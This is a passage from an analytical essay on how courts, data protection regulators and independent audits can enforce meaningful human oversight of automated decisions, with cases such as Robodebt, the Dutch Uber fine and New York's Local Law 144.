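The later English case shows how a police force can survive a similar challenge. In February 2024, live facial recognition near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother. Human involvement did not protect him from the error, as officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, a privacy campaigner, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy, which the force had revised in September 2024. The High Court rejected their challenge in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).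 The judges considered the revised policy enough to prevent arbitrary decisions because it limited the technology to three kinds of use, set criteria for watchlists and required senior authorisation. They did not have to decide whether the officers had treated Thompson's match sensibly, because his claim was about the policy. He and Carlo also did not bring an equality duty claim, the ground on which Bridges had defeated the police's reliance on a human check.

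### Robodebt: debts with no legal basis

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a public law case can achieve a great deal but can come very late. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

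Averaging annual income across fortnights goes wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a man earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. The system would assume he earned A$500 every fortnight, including those in which he truthfully reported no income, and could conclude that he had been overpaid.

Tribunal members had begun to reject such debts by 2017, but their decisions did not bind the government in other cases. The government did not appeal, and so avoided the risk of a binding ruling. Deanna Amato's test case reached the Federal Court in 2019. About a week before the hearing, the government conceded that her debt, a 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The court's order, which both sides agreed to, stated that the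 decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in that amount. Amato received A$92 in interest, Victoria Legal Aid reported.

A class action followed. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia described "a massive failure of public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it. It agreed to drop the debts, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs.

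Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated this question further. It found in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the legislation. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the 2021 settlement in September 2024. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of about A$3,800 each.

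People often cite Robodebt as a failure of human oversight, and as history that seems right, because staff who checked each case would have seen many of the errors. But the government lost because an average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Even if an employee had carefully done the same calculation by hand, the debt would have been invalid without further evidence. The money also came from the class action, whose main claim was that the government had to return what it had unlawfully collected, not from a finding that nobody had reviewed the debts.

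### Due process in the United States

American claimants have relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged software that scored them by their pupils' test results. The district used these scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The supplier treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their scores. A federal judge therefore allowed their due process claim to go to trial, but rejected their other claims. The parties settled, so there was no final ruling.

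*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some were told that their budget had fallen but not why. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated due process, because it did not properly explain the cuts, the formula was unreliable, and people had no adequate way to contest the result. Having an employee approve each budget would not have fixed these problems unless that employee could explain and correct the figure.

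In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis appealed his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret method. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other reasons for it and was free to disagree with the score. It ruled that a score must not determine a sentence and that reports containing one must include a written warning to judges about its limits. The court gave human judgment more weight than in any of the other cases here, and this helped the state. A warning seems a weak protection if the judge cannot find out how the program reached its score.

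### What decided the cases

None of the successful claimants won on the ground that a person had not examined their case. The challenge to SyRI succeeded because the system was secret and intruded on private life. Bridges won because of inadequate legal limits and failures on data protection and equality, and the Robodebt claimants won because the debts had no legal basis. The American claimants succeeded, to the extent they did, because they could not check or contest a result.

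Lawyers who can challenge a gap in a statute, policy or impact assessment will do that rather than argue that an official rubber-stamped a decision, because the gap is easier to prove. A court can find it by reading the document. To find rubber-stamping, the court would have to establish what the official did and thought, and judicial review normally avoids disputes of fact.

Supporters of judicial review could fairly reply that these rulings protect human oversight indirectly. An official cannot sensibly overrule software whose method is secret or whose error rate nobody has measured. If courts require public bodies to know how their software works and how often it is wrong, human reviewers have a better chance of doing their job. But a public body could meet these requirements and still employ reviewers who approve everything the software recommends.

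### The Tameside duty: what did the official know?

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues for closer judicial review of officials who sign off on machine recommendations. UK data protection law and Article 22 of the GDPR share a gap, because their safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Huq uses a case about schools to fill it.

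In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, England, abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools. It then had to select pupils for them before the new school year, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him in a judgment reported in 1977. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without their help.

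Huq argues that the same duty applies to an official who relies on an AI recommendation. As well as knowing the facts of the individual case, the public body should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is reliable and suitable for the task. The more heavily it relies on the system, the more it should find out. The housing officer's council might need to know how often the score is wrong, and whether anyone has tested it on people who have recently fled their homes.

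The claimant then does not have to prove what the officer was thinking in the minute before signing, which is the hardest thing to prove. She can ask for the test results, and if the council has none, she has the start of a case. Sales had also suggested that a *Tameside*-style duty could make authorities examine the risk of bias in the systems they choose.

However, the duty to inquire is weaker than it sounds. As Huq acknowledges, the authority decides how much to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. It is not enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. South Wales Police might well have survived a challenge on this basis, since it had seen nothing to suggest that its own software was biased. Bridges could rely on a statutory equality duty, which required the police to find out whether it was.

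The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this lenient standard is adequate for AI and has suggested closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies heavily on that system. Craig's concern seems stronger in practice. A council could commission one favourable test, file the report and let its officers sign whatever the software recommends. Because the council would have inquired, a claimant would have to rely on the rule against fettering discretion and prove that the officers never really decided. No court has so far adopted Huq's argument.

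The American scholar Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, goes further in linking review to testing and proposes that courts defer to agencies that audit their AI properly.

### Rules that nobody can sue on

Some governments have ordered their own departments to keep people involved in AI decisions. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI, but it also requires human oversight of "high-impact" uses, those with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issues to federal departments, requires more human involvement in decisions with greater possible effects.

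Both are instructions from one part of government to another. They may change how departments work, perhaps more than a distant threat of litigation does. But they don't give the person affected a right to sue for a breach. If an agency skips the required oversight, the officials who can object work for the same government, which may want to keep using the system.

Internal rules can still help a claimant indirectly. Sales explained that the UK Supreme Court has sometimes held that people are entitled to have their applications decided under the policy the state has adopted. An applicant could argue that a department broke its published promise of human review, much as the *Lokken* plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke promises in its insurance documents. But a department, like an insurer, can change its policy for later applicants.

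### How far judicial review reaches

Judicial review cannot help the Dublin applicant as things stand, because a bank refused her. Uber's drivers and UnitedHealth's patients could not have used it either. It can cover a private supplier's software when a public body relies on that software, as *Bridges* shows, but the claim is against the public body.

Judicial review also usually comes after the harm. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government conceded Amato's case, and Murphy recorded accounts of hardship and suicide among the people it had pursued. Challenges to a policy can come earlier, as in *Bridges*, where the technology was still being trialled, but only if someone knows about the system. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people often do not know when AI is affecting them and their rights.

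English procedure also makes these claims difficult. Claimants must normally sue within three months, which Sales thought could be far too short to work out how an opaque system operates. Courts seldom order public bodies to hand over documents, relying instead on those bodies' duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. They also rarely admit expert evidence. In the Thompson case, the judges refused to admit reports on the reach and effectiveness of facial recognition because the reports did not bear on whether the policy was lawful. Sales wanted courts to be more flexible about deadlines and experts, and to make the authority explain its system where there are signs of a wider fault. Judges could do much of this without new legislation.

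A claimant who wins often gets only a reconsideration by the same body, as under Article 22. A council that has to reconsider a case properly may reach a different decision, but that is a modest result for someone who needed a home months earlier.

Software that treated one applicant unlawfully has probably treated thousands the same way, so the court also has to decide what to do about the people who did not sue. Judges have said that they will enforce the law even if chaos results, but Sales found it hard to identify a case in which a court had ordered a remedy that it expected to cause chaos. He suggested that courts might instead give an authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system. The system would then stay in use while people who had never sued waited for the correction.

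## The case for regulators with powers to investigate and fine

Many of those people would not know that they had anything to wait for. A person refused by software sees one email, not the thousands of other refusals that would show how the organisation decides in practice. Supporters of regulators argue that only a standing public authority can examine all those decisions together. It can demand records and act without a client, including on behalf of people who never learned that anything had gone wrong.

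Data protection authorities already have most of the powers this requires. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can audit an organisation's use of personal data, inspect its premises and equipment, and order it to hand over information. It can then order changes, ban a use of data or impose a fine. Suppose the Irish authority asked the Dublin bank for every refusal in March and the times an officer opened and closed each file. If the records showed 900 refusals that took eight seconds each, the bank could hardly answer that every case was simple, though it could say that of one applicant's file if she sued alone.

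The people in those 900 files would not need to know their rights. PPC Land reports a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five respondents were unaware of their right to have a person step in when software decides something about them. People who don't know they have this right are unlikely to ask for a review, let alone sue over a bad one.

Plaintiffs can also obtain internal documents through the courts, but the *Lokken* plaintiffs won access more than two years after they sued. A regulator can ask for the same kind of records on the first day of an investigation, before anyone has proved anything.

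Regulators can also explain how they read the law before a dispute arises. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities agree common positions, did this for social media in September 2026. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) leave open the possibility that a platform makes a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR when its software chooses what to show someone, especially if the consequences could be serious. A court could disagree, but platforms now know what an investigator might ask.

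### The French drivers' complaint against Uber

The Dutch data protection authority's 2026 decision against Uber is the best example of what a regulator can do with Article 22. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Ligue filed a collective complaint with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the drivers objected to how little Uber told them, to its transfers of their data outside the EU, and to automated decisions that cut them off from the platform.

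The CNIL had to pass the complaint to the Dutch authority because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border investigations. The CNIL helped the Dutch authority analyse the evidence and examined its draft decision. The drivers did not have to hire Dutch lawyers or risk paying Uber's legal costs.

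The Dutch authority dealt with the complaint in stages. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data to the United States. The last decision, on automated deactivation, is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority announced it on 21 August.

The authority examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. If it detected possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour that raised the fare, it suspended the driver's account. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were suspended.

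The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the authority found two breaches. Uber had broken Article 22's prohibition on solely automated decisions and Article 13, which requires an organisation to tell people, when it collects their data, that it will use the data for such decisions. Mark Schenkel, a spokesman for the authority, told Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver account deactivations*, that the lack of information had kept drivers from properly understanding and challenging what had happened to them.

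The fine for both breaches together was €824,990,000, the second largest under the GDPR after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023. For breaches of this kind, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land gives Uber's 2025 turnover as about €44.5 billion, which leads to these figures:

- The highest possible fine was 4% of €44.5 billion, or €1.78 billion.
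- The actual fine was about 1.85% of turnover.
- It was therefore about 46% of the highest possible fine.

The authority was much harsher than in 2024, when its data transfer fine was only about 21% of the maximum. The Library of Congress (2024) put that maximum at about €1.37 billion, based on Uber's turnover in 2023. The maximum rose by some €400 million between the two decisions because Uber had grown. A company that grows during a long investigation can therefore face a larger fine for conduct it stopped years earlier.

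The fine equals 72% of the roughly €1.15 billion in GDPR fines that all the authorities in the European Economic Area together imposed in 2025. None of the money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Uber's reply

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine. The company calls it disproportionate and argues that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The authority agrees that the breaches have ended. That may be a fair argument for a smaller fine, but if it ruled out a fine altogether, a company could escape any penalty by stopping once an investigation began.

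Uber also disputes some of the facts. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). However, Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" made permanent deactivations by automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The appeal may have to settle whether it did.

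Even if Uber wins on permanent deactivations, the temporary ones are still at issue. Calling them brief is an argument that their effects were not serious enough for Article 22 to apply, and it leaves unanswered the charge that no person was involved. Those effects may have ranged from one lost fare for a driver suspended for an hour to missed rent for a driver suspended for a week. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, stressed that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next".

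Outsiders cannot yet judge how many drivers the fine concerns, because the authority has not published a total. Uber says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If they were the only people affected, the fine would come to about €6.5 million per driver. But that count covers one year out of a period of more than four, and leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud.

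### Why this was an easier case than most

The Dutch authority found, in the CNIL's words, a "complete absence of human intervention". An investigator can establish that from the system's design. If the software detects a low rating and closes the account without waiting for an employee, the investigator doesn't need to find out what an employee was thinking.

Weak human involvement is harder to prove than none at all. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber's staff had taken part in those decisions, so the judges had to decide whether their review was more than symbolic. The Dutch authority's published findings cover temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. They do not cover permanent deactivations for fraud, where Uber says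 a person reviewed each case. Other companies can therefore learn little from the largest fine for breaching Article 22 about how much review is enough.

A company could try to avoid a similar fine by having an employee spend a few seconds reviewing each of the software's decisions about drivers. The authority has consulted on guidance under which reviewers would need real power to overrule the software, but it has not yet won a case this large against a company whose reviewers lacked that power.

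The decision also doesn't cover how Uber's software sets pay and allocates rides, which affects drivers on every shift, whereas most may never face deactivation. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation is bringing a collective claim that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software makes these decisions. A regulator with limited staff can sensibly choose the breach that is easiest to prove, but drivers with other complaints still have to go to court.

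### Job applicants and the 2027 recruitment action

The authorities' next joint project concerns job applicants, who are even less likely than drivers to discover that a program made a decision about them. Drivers notice when their accounts close, but unsuccessful applicants usually get a polite rejection or no reply, and cannot tell whether the employer preferred someone else or a program rejected the application before anyone read it.

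In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the subject of its sixth coordinated enforcement action. Starting in 2027, national authorities will examine tools that screen candidates, including those based on AI. They will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access, which lets applicants ask what data an employer holds about them and how it used that data.

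A regulator with powers to investigate is well suited to cases where individuals would struggle to prove that human oversight was missing. Suppose a retailer's software rejects 5,000 applicants for shop jobs, and managers read only the 200 applications that remain. The retailer can truthfully say that managers choose whom to hire, even though no person considered the 5,000. A rejected applicant would struggle to show this, but a regulator could ask the retailer for all 5,200 records and check whether anyone had opened the rejected ones.

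Authorities may not ask, however. Participation is voluntary, and the announcement did not name the countries that would take part. Earlier actions, on subjects such as public bodies' use of cloud services and the role of data protection officers, led to published reports, according to the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*. A report can show that a problem is widespread without penalising any employer. If the recruitment action also ends in a report, applicants would gain evidence and perhaps clearer guidance, but not necessarily an order against the company that rejected them.

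### Who will enforce the AI Act's oversight duties

The Uber case concerned decisions already made. The AI Act lets authorities intervene earlier, because its duties cover how providers design a high-risk system and how deployers staff it. An authority could act against a lender whose overseers have no power to override a score, without first identifying anyone wrongly refused a loan.

Each EU country must appoint market surveillance authorities to do most of this work. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the large models that companies use to build many other products. For a bank's credit scoring, Article 74 of the Act normally gives the job to the country's financial supervisor, which in Ireland is the Central Bank. Data protection authorities will often supervise high-risk systems in areas such as policing and migration.

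These authorities will have powers designed for software. They can demand a provider's technical documentation and the data used to train and test the system. They can also demand the source code if documents and tests do not settle whether the system complies. An authority that finds a breach can order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. For the Dublin loan, the Central Bank could test whether the override button works and whether the officer's computer account has permission to use it.

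Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a provider that breaches its design duties or a deployer that breaches Article 26. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. A company that gives an authority misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. On Uber's 2025 turnover, the limit for an oversight breach, such as giving people no real means of controlling the system, would be about €1.34 billion. That is about €445 million less than the GDPR limit for leaving people out of a decision.

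Each country decides whether authorities can fine public bodies under the Act, so in some countries public bodies may face no fines. A welfare office there that ignored its oversight duties might receive only an order to comply, and judicial review would remain important.

Regulators cannot yet use any of these powers to help someone whose bank has neglected human oversight. The duties for credit scoring, recruitment and the Act's other listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

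The Commission justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Several countries had also missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing their authorities. It is reasonable not to fine companies for failing to meet unfinished standards. But the AI Act and the GDPR now have different timetables, and for most of 2027 regulators examining recruitment software will have only the GDPR to rely on.

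The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems have a separate deadline. A bank that keeps its existing scoring software could therefore argue in 2028 that the oversight duties still do not apply. Supervisors would then have to decide how large an update counts as a significant change. That decision could matter a good deal because companies often update such software.

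### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so states have tried to fill the gap. California did so through a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's privacy law. The state approved the rules in September 2025, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

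The rules cover decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. A business must tell people beforehand that it will use the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. A Californian who is refused a flat because of a tenant-screening program might therefore be able to appeal the refusal but not to opt out of the screening.

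The agency narrowed its proposals before adopting them, after objections from business and the governor. The final rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An earlier draft would also have covered some tools that only helped a person decide. As under Article 22, a business can avoid the rules by giving a person a real part in the decision. But California defines what that person must be able to do, including interpreting the output and changing the result, so its investigators have a clearer test to apply than the GDPR's "solely".

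The agency can audit businesses and fine them up to a maximum set per violation, not as a share of turnover. Before adjustment for inflation, the maximum is $2,500, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. A fine over one applicant would be trivial, but a business that failed to notify 10,000 people could in theory owe $25 million. Individuals cannot sue over violations of these rules, because the privacy law allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches. A Californian in the Dublin applicant's position might get nothing from the agency either, since the privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial law.

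Colorado's legislature passed a broader AI law in 2024. It required organisations that used AI in important decisions to explain an unfavourable result, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. This came closer than most American laws to the right that the Dublin applicant would want. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

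Colorado's law was to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025, after lobbying by technology companies and disagreement among legislators, the state postponed it to the end of June 2026 so that the legislature could reconsider its terms. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The law's provision for human review was therefore open to change before the attorney general could enforce it.

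### Staff, politics and overlapping duties

The complaint against Uber took six years to produce a decision on deactivation, about as long as the individual lawsuits that critics call too slow. In that time, the Dutch authority completed three large investigations of one company from one set of complaints. It could not do the same for every employer and lender in the country. According to figures cited by PPC Land, the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023.

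Regulators would reply that the number of fines is a poor measure of their work. They also issue reprimands and orders, and a warning may be enough for a company that made an honest mistake. The Dutch authority publishes a report on algorithmic risks twice a year and has planned guidance on explaining automated decisions, according to the law firm CMS. A few very large penalties might influence more companies than hundreds of small ones, provided they survive appeal.

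In July 2026 the EDPB warned the Commission that rising numbers of complaints, driven partly by AI, were stretching authorities. The AI Act will add more work, and some of it will need skills that staff who judge privacy notices may not have, such as testing a credit model or reading source code. Without staff who can read source code, an authority gains little from the power to demand it.

Large fines also attract political pressure. Sterling reports that Trump has criticised European fines on American technology companies, and that a US State Department official called them the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent, so a minister cannot lawfully tell the Dutch authority to drop the Uber case. But governments fund these authorities, and legislators can change the law they enforce. The Commission's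 separate proposal to rewrite Article 22 could have made a case like the drivers' much harder to win.

Making fines more predictable is one defence against political pressure. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on when an authority should impose a fine. The authority first checks that the law allows a fine for the breach and that it is pursuing the right party. It must then find that the party acted intentionally or negligently, and weigh what makes the breach more or less serious. If the breach is more than minor, there is a "strong presumption" in favour of a fine, although the authority must still consider whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. An authority accused of targeting American companies can respond that it followed the same method it applies to everyone. The method would also make it harder for a timid authority to let a powerful company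 off with a reprimand.

Regulators' responsibilities can also overlap. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the Dublin applicant could complain to the Data Protection Commission that software alone refused her, and to the Central Bank that the bank staff overseeing it lacked authority. The company that built the software might answer to a third regulator. Each regulator could reasonably think another was better placed to investigate, and the bank might have to give them all the same records.

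Regulators accept that this is a problem. The EDPB has published a *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements* and has asked the Commission for a law that would let regulators in different fields exchange information. The AI Act also requires authorities to take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct. That should reassure companies worried about being fined twice, but it does less for an applicant whose complaint goes unhandled because two authorities have each left it to the other.

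Her options when a regulator does not act depend heavily on where she lives. In the EU, she can challenge the rejection of her complaint in court, as OQ did, or sue the bank herself. The 2024 Colorado law gave the attorney general, an elected politician with many other duties, the sole power to enforce it. If the attorney general chose not to act, a person refused a human review could not use that law to compel one.

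## The case for independent audit

A law can require an audit every year and specify who carries it out, so the audit does not depend on an attorney general choosing to act or an applicant complaining. Supporters of audits argue that the quality of human oversight depends mostly on how an organisation runs a whole system, which is hard to judge from a single refused application.

Suppose the Dublin bank's software refuses 300 applications a day, and one credit officer checks them all. In a seven-hour day, the officer has 84 seconds for each. The screen shows the score but not the applicant's bank statements, and the officer's manager rewards staff for closing files quickly. A court hearing one applicant's claim would probably ask what the officer did with her file, and might learn that the officer looked at it and agreed with the software. An auditor who examined the staffing, the screen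 and the rewards could find that the officer had little chance of catching a mistake in anyone's file.

Gaube and colleagues similarly treat effective oversight as the joint product of people, technology and organisation. Overseers need relevant knowledge, software that makes its failures visible, and an employer that gives them time and clear responsibilities. One overseer is often not enough. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient while a system designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy across thousands. A patient who complains will probably complain about the radiologist, even if the fault is that the designer stopped checking the system's accuracy.

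Regulators can examine whole systems too, but they often start after something has gone wrong. Supporters of audits want specialists to check systems regularly before then, as accountants check company accounts.

### What makes an audit independent

Outsiders have found serious faults in AI systems that official testers missed. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of facial recognition. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested commercial systems but for years did not measure whether they worked equally well for different groups. It began to after independent researchers published an audit called Gender Shades. Some systems turned out to misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

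Despite such successes, Raji and colleagues found that most policy proposals relied on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines it, and in a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does.

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, mostly American, and found that third-party audits vary widely. For example, government inspectors visit nursing homes, while toy makers choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has to do little about the findings, the audit may be no better than one it carries out itself.

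An audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, had several of these weaknesses. HireVue commissioned it voluntarily. The auditor reviewed the documentation for one assessment but did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue also handled the publicity and required anyone reading the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### Caputo's plan for government systems

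Caputo has a detailed plan for giving audits legal force in the United States, though only for government agencies. Suppose an agency uses a model to recommend who should receive disability benefits, and an official signs each decision. The plan has these steps:

1. **The agency compiles a dossier.** This "Model and System Dossier" would join the administrative record, the file a court examines when someone challenges an agency's action. It would cover the model's purpose, training data, error rates for different groups, known failures, later changes and the officials responsible. It would also state whether a person reviews every output, only flagged cases or none, how much discretion reviewers have, and whether they use it in practice.
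2. **A material change to the model triggers fresh process.** Suppose that after retraining, the model relies mainly on medical evidence instead of work history. Applicants would need to know, even if the approval rate stayed the same, because they should now submit different documents. The agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. A large shift in approvals or worse results for one group could also trigger this duty.
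3. **Courts defer to a proper audit.** If the agency has tested and monitored the model and obtained independent verification that it meets set standards, a court would presume that the technical side of its decisions is reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed. An agency that skipped the audit would face a more sceptical court.

This would help claimants who suspect that an official approved a recommendation without reviewing it, because the official's role would be on record before anyone sued. A claimant might cite a dossier showing that officials had overruled the model in three of 40,000 cases. Caputo also wants auditors to sample officials' responses and look for people who approve recommendations faster than they could read them. Thousands of claimants could use the same audit, unlike evidence about one official's state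 of mind, which helps only one claimant.

The plan is also stricter than the *Tameside* duty that Huq would apply to officials who rely on AI. A public body would not earn deference with a single favourable test it had commissioned itself, because someone independent would have to verify the work against a defined standard.

But the plan assumes that such standards exist and that there are enough competent auditors. Nobody has agreed what would count as a pass for human review. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies, which may miss the same problems as their colleagues, with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A central office would review the systems with the greatest effects on people. Caputo suggests that this office could be part of the White House budget office, but it would then answer to the same president as most of the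 agencies it examined.

The cost of audits is also uncertain. Caputo expects it to grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems, partly because AI could do some of the checking, but accepts that if this is wrong, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork.

Agencies would also have to disclose which systems they use. State auditors found that New York City relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). If an agency did not report a tool, there would be no dossier on it to check.

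The most serious risk comes from courts deferring to the audit. If auditors test the model thoroughly but barely look at the reviewers, an agency whose officials approve everything could still pass. A court would then presume that the agency's system was reasonable, and the claimant could be worse off than if there had been no audit. To avoid this, the audit standards would have to make a pass depend partly on what reviewers do.

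### Existing audit schemes

Several existing laws require some kind of examination, though none gives it the legal effect that Caputo proposes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of software that employers use in hiring and promotion.

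| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | The employer | The platform | Usually nobody, since the provider checks its own system |
| Who pays? | The employer | The platform | The provider |
| What does the examiner check? | How often the tool favours candidates of each sex and race | Whether the platform has met its duties under the Act | Whether the system's design meets the Act's requirements |
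| Who sees the result? | The public sees a summary | Regulators see the report, and the public sees a version without confidential material | Authorities can demand the documents |
| What follows a failure? | No duty to change the tool | The platform must make changes or explain why not, and the European Commission can investigate and impose fines | The provider must fix the system before selling it |
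| Is human oversight in scope? | No | Partly | The design is, but the deployer's staffing is not |

The Digital Services Act probably comes closest to requiring an outside audit of human review. Article 20 lets users complain when a platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The annual audit covers this duty, so an auditor must judge whether the platform meets it.

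The Act also limits some conflicts of interest. An audit firm cannot take the job if it sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous year, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, a concern Raji and colleagues raised when the law was still a proposal.

The AI Act's conformity assessment is mostly self-assessment for the uses that affect individuals. The company that built the Dublin bank's credit-scoring software will check its own product, including the human oversight features that Article 14 requires, and declare that it complies. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which resembles Caputo's trigger.

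Nobody has to audit how the bank uses the software. Before first using it, the bank must assess the likely effects on people's rights and describe how people will oversee the software, but the bank writes this assessment itself. The provider could therefore truthfully certify that the override button works, while the bank gave its only credit officer 84 seconds to decide whether to press it.

### What New York's audits found

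Local Law 144 is the best-studied of these schemes, and its record is poor. It took effect in July 2023, after two delays. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit centres on the impact ratio. If a tool advances 60 of 200 male applicants and 45 of 200 female applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 does not require an employer to do anything about a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out.

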